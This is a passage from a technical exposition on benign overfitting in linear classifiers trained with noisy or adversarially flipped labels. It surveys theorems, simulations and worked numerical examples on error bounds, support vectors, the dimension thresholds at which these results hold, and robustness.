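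The next step is to follow the signal part of the weights, μ·w. The last assumption ensures that μ·zₖ lies between ½‖μ‖² and (3/2)‖μ‖² for every correctly labelled example, and between the negatives of these values for every mislabelled one. In the worst case, seven eighths of the pull raises μ·w at the lowest rate while one eighth lowers it at the highest rate. The net gain per step is then

(7/8 · 1/2 − 1/8 · 3/2)a‖μ‖²L = ¼a‖μ‖²L.

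The published proof limits the wrong labels' share of the total loss to a quarter, but at that share the two sides could cancel exactly. This error is harmless because a larger C lowers the limit to an eighth.

Meanwhile, the same step cannot lengthen w by more than aL√(c₁p), since no input is longer than √(c₁p). Adding up both quantities over the whole of training and dividing one by the other gives

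w·μ/‖w‖ ≥ ‖μ‖²/(4√(c₁p)).

For sub-Gaussian noise, the clean-label error is at most exp(−c(w·μ)²/‖w‖²), and the theorem follows.

It is surprising that n does not appear in the exponent, since more examples should give a better estimate of μ. The reason is that the bound on ‖w‖ adds the lengths of the n pulls as if they all pointed the same way. Nearly orthogonal vectors of similar length have a sum that is shorter than this by a factor of about √n. The loss-ratio lemma and the limits on dot products are enough to make this rigorous. They bound the lengthening per step by a constant times aL√(p/n), which improves the clean-label bound to

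exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/p)

with a different constant c. This is an inference from the lemmas rather than a result that Chatterji and Long state, but it agrees with the minimum-norm calculation, in which (w·μ/‖w‖)² is close to (1 − 2η)²n‖μ‖⁴/p when r is small. Hashimoto and colleagues report that later work strengthened the theorem for noisy labels. The new exponent equals r‖μ‖² up to the constant, compared with ‖μ‖² for the best possible classifier.

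### An adversary who sees the sample

The theorem assumes that the corrupted examples are independent draws from a distribution, so it does not cover an adversary who sees the sample before choosing which m labels to flip. However, the proof depends very little on how the labels were flipped.

The proof uses probability only to establish a few facts about the training set. The lengths of the inputs and the sizes of their dot products do not depend on the labels, since multiplying an input by −1 changes neither. These lengths and dot products ensure separability under any labelling. The limits on μ·zₖ hold because ỹₖ(μ·xₖ), which uses the true label ỹₖ, lies between ½‖μ‖² and (3/2)‖μ‖² for every k. The last fact is the number of wrong labels, which is limited here by a fixed budget of m flips instead of a sampling argument. The rest of the proof is deterministic, so the loss-ratio lemma, the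 bound on w·μ and the convergence to the maximum-margin direction hold for any training set with these properties.

One passage in the appendix of Chatterji and Long has to change. They divide the examples into correctly and wrongly labelled ones and treat the correctly labelled group as centred on μ. This holds for random flips, but an adversary who targets particular inputs, even one who commits in advance, leaves a correctly labelled group with a different mean. Proving the facts for all n examples with their true labels fixes this, because ỹₖxₖ then has mean μ for every example and the same inequalities apply.

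The proof therefore appears to give a stronger result than the theorem. If m/n is at most 1/C and the other assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs and true labels, the clean-label error is at most exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p) simultaneously for every choice of up to m flips. There are more than 10¹³ ways to flip 10 labels out of 100, but there is no need to count them because one favourable event covers them all. This is an inference from the published proof, and Chatterji and Long do not state it. The sharper exponent with the factor n carries over in the same way.

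Bounds of the same form hold for chosen and random flips, but the constants leave room for chosen flips to do much more damage. The result depends on the adversary leaving the inputs alone. An adversary who could replace inputs might insert a copy of an existing one with the opposite label, and no classifier could then fit the training data exactly.

### When every example is a support vector

When every example is a support vector, the maximum-margin and minimum-norm classifiers coincide, so the error formula for the minimum-norm classifier applies to both. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) gives an exact test for when this happens. For each example, the minimum-norm classifier is computed from all the others, and its score on the omitted example is multiplied by that example's recorded label (+1 or −1). Every example is a support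 vector if and only if all these products are below 1.

The earlier pair of inputs, (1, 2, 0) and (6, 0, 2), both labelled +1, fails the test. The minimum-norm classifier for the first input alone is (0.2, 0.4, 0), which already gives the second a score of 1.2. The second input therefore has no influence on the maximum-margin classifier.

A mislabelled example rarely drops out like this. The other examples usually push its score towards its true class, so the score has the wrong sign for its given label. If some examples are not support vectors, they are mostly correctly labelled, and wrong labels make up a larger share of the support vectors than of the training set.

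The test also gives the number of dimensions at which all examples become support vectors. If the inputs are Gaussian noise and the labels are unrelated to them, the score on an omitted example is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation √(n/p). The largest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero, or √((2n log n)/p), which is less than 1 when p exceeds 2n log n. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that this threshold is correct. As n grows, the probability that all examples are support vectors tends to 0 just below 2n log n dimensions and to 1 just above, with a transition no wider than the order of n√log n. For n = 100, the threshold is about 920 dimensions. In simulations with 400 datasets for each combination of n and p, they found the transition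 in the same place for all six input distributions they tried. They conjecture that the transition occurs at a far higher dimension if one measures the length of w by the sum of the absolute weights.

The number of coordinates can be misleading when their variances are unequal. Hsu and colleagues show that the ratio of the total variance to the largest single variance matters most, and that it must be well above n log n. They illustrate this with 32 examples and 32,769 features made of sine and cosine waves. All 32 examples were support vectors when the ratio was about 22, but only 18 were when the variance was concentrated on a few features and the ratio was 2.2. Under older theory, having many support vectors was a bad sign, because one classical bound on the error is the fraction of examples that are support vectors. When every example is a support vector, this bound is 100% and gives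 no information about the actual error.

In the two-cluster model, the other examples carry signal as well as noise, which moves the scores of correctly labelled examples closer to 1. In the standard example, a classifier trained without a given example scores it at 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.088, so a score of 1 is nearly nine standard deviations above the mean. For practical purposes, all the examples are therefore support vectors, even with 10 random flips, so the error rates calculated for the minimum-norm classifier also apply to the maximum-margin classifier.

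This also shows where the loss ratio ends up. Over the course of training, the total pull of each example becomes its coefficient in w, so the losses end up in the same proportion as the sizes of the coefficients. With 10 wrong labels in the standard example, a wrong label ends with a loss about 1.45 times that of a right one, and the 10 together exert 14% of the total pull. To leading order, the ratio is

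(1 + s)/(1 − s), with s = r(1 − 2η)/(1 + r).

It is close to 1 when r is small and approaches (1 − η)/η when r is large. For 10% wrong labels, this upper limit is 9, as in the single-coordinate case. Requiring r to be small therefore keeps the classifier far from the point where wrong labels have as much total influence as right ones. A larger ratio makes the proof harder but need not make the classifier worse, because a strong signal can compensate for it.

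If an adversary chooses the flips after seeing the sample, the score on an omitted example is no longer independent of the flips, and the threshold of 2n log n does not apply. Hsu and colleagues note that an earlier result of Muthukumar and colleagues holds for all labellings at once. With equal variances, that result requires p to be well above n² log n, which is also the order that Chatterji and Long assume.

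Chatterji and Long's assumptions imply that the two classifiers are equal whatever the labels are. In each row of the Gram matrix, the off-diagonal entries add up to a small fraction ε of the smallest diagonal entry. The coefficients solve XXᵀα = y, and in the i-th equation the other examples contribute at most ε/(1 − ε) in total. If ε is less than one half, this is too small to reverse the sign of yᵢ. Every coefficient then has the same sign as its label, which is another form of Hsu and colleagues' test. In the standard example, the off-diagonal entries of a typical row add up to more than 80% of the diagonal entry, so this argument gives no guarantee against an adversary there.

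### The size of the constants

The theorem does not specify C or c, so one cannot check its assumptions for an actual dataset. But the standard example would fail them even if C were 1, because n² log(n/δ) is about 76,000 for δ = 0.05 and the example has only 10,000 dimensions. About 46% of training sets also violate the limits on μ·zₖ, because at least one of the 100 values has a size outside the range from 15 to 45. Even if the assumptions held, the bound would be useless here. Since ‖μ‖⁴/p is 0.09, the exponential term is above 91% for any c up to 1, while the calculated error without flips is 0.43%.

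The proof indicates roughly how large the constants would be. The appendix allows the squared length of an input to reach 10p, so c₁ is at least 10 and the limit on the loss ratio is at least 400. At that limit, wrong labels account for less than one eighth of the total loss only if at most one label in 3,200 is wrong. The inequality in the loss-ratio lemma would then require nearly 50 billion dimensions for 100 examples. These numbers are extreme because the proof is general and uses loose bounds. For Gaussian noise in 10,000 dimensions, the squared lengths vary by only 1.4%, and the loss ratio is 1.45 with 10 wrong labels. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the error depends on p and ‖μ‖ than for how many wrong labels a given classifier can tolerate.

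### Simulations outside the guarantee

Chatterji and Long also simulated maximum-margin classifiers with 100 training examples and at most 3,000 dimensions, far fewer than the theorem requires. Every attribute was +1 or −1. Of these, s attributes each matched the true class with probability ½ + γ, and the rest took either value with equal probability, which gives ‖μ‖² = 4γ²s. They randomly flipped training and test labels at the same rate η and averaged the results over 500 draws. The training error was always zero.

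In the first simulation, 5% of the labels were wrong and 100 attributes each matched the class with probability 0.7. As the number of attributes p rose from 100 to 3,000, the test error first fell, as in double descent, and then rose again. The rise is expected when irrelevant attributes are added and the signal stays the same. For this setting, the leading-order formula for the minimum-norm classifier gives a clean-label error of about 1.3% at p = 2,000 and 2.2% at p = 3,000.

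The other simulations used a flip rate of 10%. With 50 relevant attributes and γ = 0.2 or γ = 0.3, the error dipped and then rose slowly as p increased. With p fixed at 500, the error fell for every value of γ as the number of relevant attributes grew from 100 to 500.

In the last simulation, γ was 0.1 and the number of relevant attributes, s, grew with p. The error stayed constant with s = √p, and Chatterji and Long report that it approached the best possible value with s = p^0.55 and s = p^0.65. For those two settings, the formula gives clean-label errors of about 33% and 18% respectively at p = 3,000, so the error was probably still far from that value. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the predicted trend than for near-optimal accuracy.

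Together, the theorem and simulations suggest that the assumption of more than n² log(n/δ) dimensions is an artefact of the proof. The simulations used only random label flips, so they do not show whether the same is true when an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

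## How many dimensions and how strong a signal are needed

Extra dimensions let the classifier fit a wrong label with a smaller change in the weights, but they also add noise that dilutes a signal of fixed strength. The table shows both effects for n = 100 and ‖μ‖² = 30, using the closed-form approximation for the minimum-norm classifier. The last column is for the averaging classifier, whose weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its recorded label. This classifier is not required to fit every label, so a wrong label only cancels part of what the right ones contribute.

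| Dimensions p | r | Error with no flips | Error with 10 flips | Averaging classifier, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | under 0.001% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.43% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 17% | 23% | 23% |

In 1,000 dimensions, almost all of the error comes from fitting the wrong labels, since the averaging classifier does very well with the same 10 wrong labels in its data. In 100,000 dimensions, fitting them adds almost no error, but the classifier is wrong 17% of the time even when every label is right.

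The first row is rough. At p = 1,000 the approximation makes ‖w‖² about 10% too small, and correcting this raises the error with 10 flips to about 0.6%. According to Hsu and colleagues' test, a few correctly labelled examples are also no longer support vectors, so the maximum-margin classifier differs slightly from the minimum-norm one. The best number of dimensions is higher when some labels are wrong. With the same correction, the error is lowest at around 2,000 dimensions with 10 flips, compared with about 660 with clean labels.

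### Three sources of error

Multiplying out the approximation for m flips gives

(‖w‖/w·μ)² ≈ [4η(1 − η)n/p + (1 + 4η(1 − η))/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴)]/(1 − 2η)².

Hashimoto and colleagues proved that this is the right form under much weaker assumptions. For noise with equal variances, they show that the error on noisy test labels exceeds η by at most a constant times

(ηn/p + 1/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴))/(1 − 2η)².

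If the noise is sub-Gaussian, the excess is much smaller, because it falls exponentially in the inverse of this expression.

The term p/(n‖μ‖⁴) measures dilution and grows with the number of dimensions. The term 1/‖μ‖² comes from the overlap between the two classes and would remain even for a classifier pointing exactly along μ. The term ηn/p equals m/p and comes from fitting the wrong labels. For 10 flips, the approximation gives a wrong-label term of 0.036 and a dilution term of 0.011 at p = 1,000. At p = 10,000, the wrong-label term falls to 0.0036 and the dilution term rises to 0.11, so dilution matters far more.

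The wrong-label term comes from fitting the mislabelled examples. Suppose the signal is so strong that a very short component of w along it gives every correctly labelled example a score of 1. That component also gives each mislabelled example a score of 1 towards its true class, but fitting the recorded label requires a score of 1 towards the other class, so w has to use the example's noise to shift the score by 2. The noise vector has length √p, so the shortest addition to w that does this has length 2/√p and squared length 4/p. The additions for different examples are almost at right angles, so m mislabelled examples add about 4m/p to ‖w‖².

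The minimum-norm classifier shortens w a little further by lowering the signal's contribution to 1 − 2η and spreading the correction over all the examples. This brings the total to 4η(1 − η)n/p.

### When a stronger signal stops helping

If the labels are clean, the error keeps falling as the signal grows, but with wrong labels an error term of m/p remains however strong the signal is. For a fixed noise rate, a stronger signal stops helping when ‖μ‖² is near p/n, that is, when r is near 1. With only a few wrong labels, it keeps helping until ‖μ‖² is around p/m.

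At p = 1,000 with 10 flips, raising ‖μ‖² from 30 to 300 increases the ratio w·μ/‖w‖ from 2.6 to 4.0. Raising ‖μ‖² to 3,000 increases the ratio only to 4.2, which is also its limit. Without flips, the same three signals give ratios of 4.7, 17 and 55. The limit does little harm here, since a ratio of 4.2 means about one error in 75,000, and the limit rises to 13 at p = 10,000. The limit becomes a serious problem when p is not much larger than n. With 200 dimensions and 10 flips, the minimum-norm classifier would still have an error rate of about 9% with an arbitrarily strong signal.

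Hashimoto and colleagues explain the transition geometrically. If the noise vectors are exactly at right angles to one another and to μ, the classifier's direction comes from a weighted average of two vectors, one determined by the correctly labelled examples and the other by the mislabelled ones. The weights are close to 1 − η and η when the signal is weak, but each approaches one half when it is strong, even if only a small minority of examples are mislabelled. For 10 flipped labels and ‖μ‖² = 30, the formula gives the mislabelled group a weight of 10% at p = 100,000, 14% at p = 10,000 and 31% at p = 1,000.

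A stronger signal can also widen the angle between w and μ. At p = 10,000 with 10 flipped labels, the angle grows from 61 to 77 degrees when ‖μ‖² rises from 300 to 3,000. The error still falls, because it depends on the distance from μ to the decision boundary, w·μ/‖w‖, which increases from 8.3 to 12.5.

Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, write the classifier trained on noisy labels as a random multiple of the one trained on clean labels, plus a component at right angles to it. When the signal is very strong, the multiple is negative almost half the time, but their bound on w·μ stays practically the same.

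Such small distances are enough because the inputs have so many dimensions. In the standard example with 10 flips, most inputs of the class centred on μ lie near a sphere of radius 100 around μ, and the boundary passes only 2.0 from the centre. It cuts off only 2.3% of the sphere's surface, because in 10,000 dimensions almost all of that surface lies within a few units of any given plane through the centre. In three dimensions, a boundary at the same distance would cut off nearly half.

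Hashimoto and colleagues show that the transition is a real feature of the problem by giving a lower bound with the same three terms. The bound requires the direction of a noise vector to be independent of its length and distributed fairly evenly, as it is for Gaussian noise with equal variances.

Their theorems differ in one factor. The general bounds divide by (1 − 2η)², but a later theorem for Gaussian noise divides by 1 − 2η. The square is correct, since the proof of the later theorem derives it and w·μ is proportional to 1 − 2η. With 10% wrong labels, the square makes little difference (a factor of 1.56 rather than 1.25), but with 45% it makes the factor 100 rather than 10.

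### The threshold for benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign if the error of the interpolating classifier approaches the best possible error as the amount of data grows. For Gaussian noise with comparable variances and a fixed noise rate, Hashimoto and colleagues identify exactly when this happens, provided that p is well above n². Overfitting is benign if ‖μ‖ grows faster than (p/n)^(1/4), and provably not benign if ‖μ‖ stays at or below a constant multiple of that rate.

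This threshold, at ‖μ‖² near √(p/n), is much lower than the point at which a stronger signal stops helping, at ‖μ‖² near p/n. Signals between the two are weak compared with the noise in a single input but strong enough for the n examples together to reveal the direction of μ.

In the table at the start of the section, ‖μ‖ is 5.5. (p/n)^(1/4) is 1.8 for 1,000 dimensions, 3.2 for 10,000 and 5.6 for 100,000, so the bottom row is almost exactly at the threshold. If ‖μ‖ equals (p/n)^(1/4) while p/n keeps growing, the approximate error approaches about 16% with clean labels and 21% with a tenth of the labels wrong. Both are better than guessing, but the best possible error tends to zero.

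The requirement that p exceed n² appears stricter than necessary. For Gaussian noise with equal variances, Wang and Thrampoulidis had already proved the sharper form of Chatterji and Long's bound, with the factor n in the exponent, in 2022. As Hashimoto and colleagues restate it, their result requires p to be at least a constant times the largest of n log n, n√(log n)‖μ‖ and n‖μ‖². In the standard example these three quantities are about 460, 1,200 and 3,000, so 10,000 dimensions would be enough if the constant were 3. However, the requirement involving n‖μ‖² keeps r small, which excludes strong signals.

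Hashimoto and colleagues cover strong signals, but for sub-Gaussian noise with equal variances they require p to be at least a constant times n²/η². Fewer wrong labels make this condition harder to satisfy. With one wrong label among 100, p must be at least 100 million times the constant. The condition is there to keep the proof's error terms small compared with η, and it doesn't mean that rare mistakes do more damage. The theorem is therefore least useful when only a few labels are wrong, which is where the approximation predicts the least harm.

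Their simulations support the threshold in far fewer dimensions. They set ‖μ‖ = nᵃ and p = nᵇ, which puts the threshold at a = (b − 1)/4, flipped 10% of the labels and averaged the results over 10 repetitions. With a = 0.2, the error approached the noise rate for both b = 1.2 and b = 1.45. It did not at the threshold values, a = 0.05 and a = 0.1125 respectively. The case with a = 0.2 and b = 1.2 combines a strong signal with p far below n², and no theorem about wrong labels was available for that combination. Training stopped once the direction of the weights barely changed from one step to the next. Since that direction converges very slowly, the simulated classifiers may still have been some way from the maximum-margin one.

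### Limits that apply to every classifier

The need for a minimum signal is not peculiar to interpolation. Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2021), in *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model*, cite a result for clean labels and noise with equal variances. If a method knows only that ‖μ‖ is at least Δ, and has no information about the direction of μ beyond the training data, the lowest error it can guarantee is about

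exp(−Δ⁴/(2(Δ² + p/n))).

Without flips, the approximation for the minimum-norm classifier gives (w·μ/‖w‖)² ≈ ‖μ‖⁴/(‖μ‖² + p/n). The normal tail falls roughly like exp(−z²/2), so the exponent is the same. With clean labels and p much larger than n, fitting the data exactly therefore does not increase the error at this level of precision, and no other method could avoid the dilution without knowing more about μ.

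Such knowledge may be available if only a few coordinates matter. In the rare-weak model, s of the p coordinates have class means of +γ and −γ, and the others are pure noise, so ‖μ‖² = γ²s. Donoho and Jin studied it with clean labels, and Chatterji and Long added wrong ones. Their bound on the clean-label error becomes

exp(−cγ⁴s²/p).

With n and γ fixed, the bound falls towards zero if s grows faster than √p. Chatterji and Long cite a 2009 result by Jin that learning is impossible, under certain conditions, if n is fixed and s grows no faster than √p. In that setting, the maximum-margin classifier works almost down to this limit, although it has no step for identifying the relevant coordinates.

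A classifier trained on more examples needs fewer relevant coordinates. If γ stays constant and p = n^2.5, Chatterji and Long's bound is useful only when s grows faster than n^1.25. Hashimoto and colleagues' threshold corresponds to n^0.75 because it includes the benefit of averaging over n examples.

A method that selects coordinates can do much better than the minimum-norm classifier when each relevant coordinate has a strong signal. The standard example has ‖μ‖² = 30, which could come from 30 relevant coordinates with γ = 1 or 3,000 with γ = 0.1. The minimum-norm classifier has the same error in both cases, since rotating the inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. But with 100 examples, the average of a coordinate multiplied by the recorded label has a standard error of about 0.1. At γ = 1, even with 10 wrong labels, the relevant coordinates would stand out by eight standard errors,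 and a method that kept only those would have an error close to the best possible. At γ = 0.1, the relevant coordinates would be hard to distinguish from the irrelevant ones.

### Noise with unequal variances

As with the count of support vectors, the number of coordinates is a poor guide when their variances are unequal. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the noise along its principal directions, in descending order. Two noise vectors have a typical dot product of √(Σλᵢ²), while their squared length is about Σλᵢ. They are therefore as close to right angles as they would be in

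(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

dimensions of equal variance. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 coordinates have variance 1,000 and the rest have variance 1. The effective number of dimensions is then only 40, which is less than the number of examples. This number also takes the place of p in the wrong-label term of the bound that Tsigler and colleagues prove.

A few noisy directions need not ruin the classifier, because it can learn to give them little weight. Tsigler and colleagues allow for this by setting aside the k strongest directions, where k is small compared with n, and looking only at the rest. For Gaussian noise, their condition is

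λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + … > c(nλₖ₊₁ + √(n(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …))),

where c is a large constant. In the example with k = 10, the left side is 9,990 and the bracket on the right is about 1,100, so the condition holds for c up to 9.

The reasoning comes from regression, where fitting k strong directions to n noisy labels picks up roughly k/n of the label noise, as in any ordinary fit with k weights. The remaining noise is spread over so many weak directions that a new input is almost at right angles to it. Tsigler and colleagues show that when the signal is very strong and some labels are wrong, their classification guarantee depends on the same quantities as the noise term in regression. With 10 strong directions and 100 examples, about a tenth of the label noise would remain harmful.

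Their upper bound on the error has no matching lower bound when labels are wrong, so the true error could be smaller. The upper bound also improves too slowly as the noise rate η falls. Reducing η from 10% to 1% shrinks its wrong-label term by a factor of about 4.4, compared with 10 in the bound of Hashimoto and colleagues.

It also matters where the signal lies. For clean labels, Cao, Gu and Belkin proved in 2021 a bound with the exponent

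−cn‖μ‖⁴/(nμᵀΣμ + Σλᵢ² + nλ₁²),

where Σ without an index is the covariance matrix of the noise. Dividing μᵀΣμ by ‖μ‖² gives the noise variance along the signal, so a signal in a quiet direction is worth more than an equally long one in a noisy direction. Hashimoto and colleagues use only the largest variance. They note that this makes their bound looser in general but equally good, up to constants, when all the variances are similar.

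Interpolation can even be an advantage when the variances are unequal. Minsker and colleagues prove that, with clean labels, the minimum-norm classifier can outperform regularised classifiers, which allow some training error to keep the weights small. Their result applies when a few directions are much noisier than the rest and contain at most a fifth of ‖μ‖². In the example with 10 noisy coordinates, suppose that ‖μ‖² = 30 and that the signal lies entirely in the other coordinates. The averaging classifier, the extreme case of regularisation, would have an error of 46%. By a rough calculation, the minimum-norm classifier would have an error of about 19%, because fitting the labels forces it to reduce the weights on the noisy coordinates. In the earlier case of equal variances and wrong labels, the averaging classifier did better.

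### Heavy tails and inputs of different lengths

Earlier theorems assumed that extreme noise is rare and that all inputs have nearly the same length. Hashimoto and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their model, each noise vector is a mixture of independent coordinates multiplied by a random scale g that differs between examples. The coordinates need only a finite moment of some order above two.

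Fitting a mislabelled example increases ‖w‖² by about 4 divided by the squared length of its noise, so wrong labels on short inputs increase it the most. If input lengths vary and the average of g² is 1, the wrong-label term becomes ηn/p times the average of 1/g², and that average is always at least 1. The dilution term is divided by the same average, because short inputs also carry more information about μ.

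Under the weaker assumptions, the error bound is no longer exponentially small, and the theorem needs many more dimensions. If the coordinates have a finite fourth moment and g is constant, p must be of order n³, or about a million for 100 examples. The required power of n grows without limit as the order of the highest finite moment approaches two.

In simulations with p = n^1.8 and ‖μ‖ = n^0.3, Hashimoto and colleagues drew the noise from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails with fewer degrees of freedom. The error fell towards the noise rate with about 2.1, 2.4 and 3 degrees of freedom but stayed high with 1.8 and 1.9, where the variance is infinite. This suggests that finite variance is necessary, although they have no proof.

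### Adding an intercept

Most classifiers used in practice have an intercept, but the theorems above leave it out. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, extends the results of Hashimoto and colleagues by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. The weight on this coordinate is the intercept, and it counts towards the length of the weight vector, unlike the intercept in the usual support vector machine.

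The extra coordinate adds 1 to the dot product of every pair of inputs, which makes the inputs slightly less orthogonal. The effect is negligible when all variances equal 1. In the standard example, dot products between different inputs are already around 100 in size, and Kondo shows that the threshold (p/n)^(1/4) and the required number of dimensions stay the same.

Unequal variances add a condition on the total variance of the noise. If g is constant and the signal is of moderate strength, the total must be at least of order n² for clean labels and n²/η for noisy labels. Kondo concludes that high label noise requires more dimensions, but the factor 1/η is largest when wrong labels are rare. This factor comes from the same step in the proof as the one in the theorem of Hashimoto and colleagues. The condition also depends on the units, since multiplying all the inputs by 10 raises the total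 variance a hundredfold while the extra coordinate stays at 1. Kondo points out that the conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and that the extra factors may result from how the proof bounds the effect of the intercept.

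## Comparing random flips with flips chosen by an adversary

The error rates given so far for the standard example assume that the labels were flipped at random. Chatterji and Long's bound also covers some adversaries, but its constants are too loose to show how much more damage ten chosen flips do than ten random ones. That difference depends on where the inputs lie and how many dimensions they have.

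### A limit for every method

Suppose each coordinate of an input is an independent standard normal variable and the true label is the sign of u·x for some unit vector u. The boundary between the classes is then a plane through the origin, and many inputs lie close to it, unlike in the two-cluster model. A second plane through the origin, at an angle θ to the first, gives a different label to the inputs in the wedge between the two. *Revisiting Perceptron* (2017) gives the probability of landing in this wedge as θ/π for inputs spread evenly over all directions, as these are. For an angle of 18 degrees, the probability is 10%.

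An adversary who may flip 10% of the labels can reverse every label in that wedge. The second plane then fits the recorded labels perfectly. The data would be exactly the same if the second plane were the true one and all the labels were correct, so no method can distinguish the two cases, however much data it has.

Even the best compromise between the possible true boundaries leaves a worst-case error of 10%. If the recorded labels follow some plane exactly, the true boundary could be either of the two planes that lie 18 degrees to each side of it, with 10% of the labels flipped. These two planes disagree on 20% of inputs, so any classifier's errors in the two cases add up to at least 20%, and at least one of those errors is 10% or more. In general, if an adversary can flip a share η of the labels, no method can guarantee a clean-label error below η for such inputs.

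Random flips at the same rate leave nine out of ten labels in the wedge correct. The true plane disagrees with 10% of the recorded labels, while the plane 18 degrees away disagrees with 18%. With 100 examples, about ten fall in the wedge, and the probability that random flips reverse all ten is one in ten billion. According to *Revisiting Perceptron*, the gap between the two planes' disagreement rates is at least (1 − 2η)θ/π even under Massart noise, so the true plane is still identifiable.

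Chosen flips also make the computation harder. For Gaussian inputs, *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) presents a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest that any plane achieves on the recorded labels. Known complexity results rule out anything much better in polynomial time, and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) confirms that strong barriers remain even for Gaussian inputs. Under Massart noise with η below one half, however, *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that can get as close to the best error as desired, and it runs in polynomial time if neither class is rare. Neither algorithm has to fit every label.

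### Why separated clusters are harder to attack

In the two-cluster model with ‖μ‖² = 30, the wedge between the true boundary and a false plane tilted 18 degrees from it contains about one input in ten million. For the wedge to contain 10% of the inputs, the adversary has to tilt the false plane 76 degrees from the true boundary, so that it cuts through both clusters. A method that assumes there are two clusters can reject such a plane, because the positions of the inputs show where the classes are and the adversary cannot change those positions.

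An interpolating classifier doesn't use this knowledge. If n is much larger than p and the adversary relabels the data to match the plane at 76 degrees, any linear classifier that fits every label must have a boundary close to that plane, and it will get about 10% of new examples wrong no matter how clear the clusters are. If the same number of labels were flipped at random, usually no linear classifier would fit them all. Well-separated clusters therefore protect an interpolating classifier only if it has enough dimensions to fit the wrong labels in some other way.

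In the standard example, if the adversary flips ten examples on the far side of the 76-degree plane, their noise vectors share a component of length only about 1.7, compared with 100 for the whole noise vector. A leading-order calculation gives the minimum-norm classifier an error of 2.1%, slightly less than the 2.3% for ten random flips. The damage is smaller because the chosen examples lie closer to the true boundary than average, so flipping them removes less of the signal.

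Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proved a general result of this kind for a method that need not fit every label. The method minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), with a limit on the length of w. Each example has a limited pull on the weights, so the effect of the wrong labels is limited by the sum of their pulls. If the inputs have length 1 and an adversary can replace them, m bad examples can all pull in the same direction, for a total pull of length m. If the adversary can only flip labels, the total is much shorter, because the inputs point in such different directions.

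For a sample of about p examples with a constant share of wrong labels, its length is at most on the order of m/√p. The method then tolerates a constant share of flips chosen by an adversary with almost no loss of accuracy, if the margin is at least a constant multiple of 1/√p. The proof also needs a condition Talwar calls "dense pancakes": for any direction w, nearly every input must have about the same score as a sizeable proportion of the correctly labelled examples. A classifier that gets one such input wrong must then get many others wrong too.

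Talwar notes that without assumptions like these, the error on uncorrupted data can be as high as η/(1 − η). This matches the sharper form of Kearns and Li's limit for replaced inputs. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) gives that form as a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) for an error of ε.

### Random noise and arbitrary errors in regression

Results on regression make it possible to compare the two kinds of error for inputs with unequal variances. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, assume that each label is a linear function of the input plus random noise with variance σ² and mean zero, whatever the input. With λ₁, λ₂ and so on now standing for the variances of the inputs, let k be the smallest number of directions that one has to set aside so that

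λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + … ≥ bnλₖ₊₁

for a certain constant b, and let R be the effective number of dimensions of the rest, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² with both sums starting at k + 1. If k is a small enough fraction of n, fitting the noise adds an expected squared error of the order of

σ²(k/n + n/R).

The k strong directions contribute the first term, and the weak directions contribute the second. Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, so the noise becomes harmless exactly when k is much smaller than n and R is much larger than n.

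The signal also requires the total variance to be small compared with n times the largest variance. Together, these conditions are hard to meet with a fixed, infinite list of variances. For example, if λₖ is proportional to 1/(k^α log^β(k + 1)), they hold only for α = 1 and β > 1. They are much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than n.

Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, make no assumption about the errors. Let ξ be the list of differences between the recorded labels and the true linear function. An adversary may choose ξ after seeing all the inputs. For Gaussian inputs with few strong directions, the squared error of the minimum-norm solution on new examples is at most a constant times

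‖ξ‖²/n + ‖h‖²(λ_cn + λ_cn+1 + …)/n,

where h is the vector of true weights and c is a constant. They recover this bound from a more general theorem, after Chinot and Lerasle (2020) had proved it in *On the robustness of the minimum $\ell_2$ interpolator*.

The first term comes from the training inputs, where the scores of an interpolating solution differ from the true ones by exactly ξ, so the average squared error is ‖ξ‖²/n. The theorem guarantees that the error on new inputs is not much larger. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, this term does not shrink as n grows, whereas the error from random noise can shrink.

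In the worst case, no method can reduce this term by more than a constant factor. If the adversary may choose any ξ with ‖ξ‖² ≤ nε², then for every method there are true weights and errors for which the squared error is at least ε²/16 with probability at least 3/8. The proof resembles the argument about the two planes. The adversary makes the errors a linear function of the inputs, so they look like a signal.

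When the errors are independent of the inputs and the signal is weak, Chinot and Lerasle's theorem gives a smaller lower bound for the minimum-norm solution, of order ‖ξ‖²/max(n, k̄), where k̄ is the number of directions needed to cover most of the variance outside the strongest few. (Their corollary uses the minimum of n and k̄, but the theorem yields the maximum, and the minimum would contradict Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound.) With equal variances, k̄ is close to p, so this lower bound is far below ‖ξ‖²/n when p is much larger than n.

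### From squared error to wrong labels and wrong predictions

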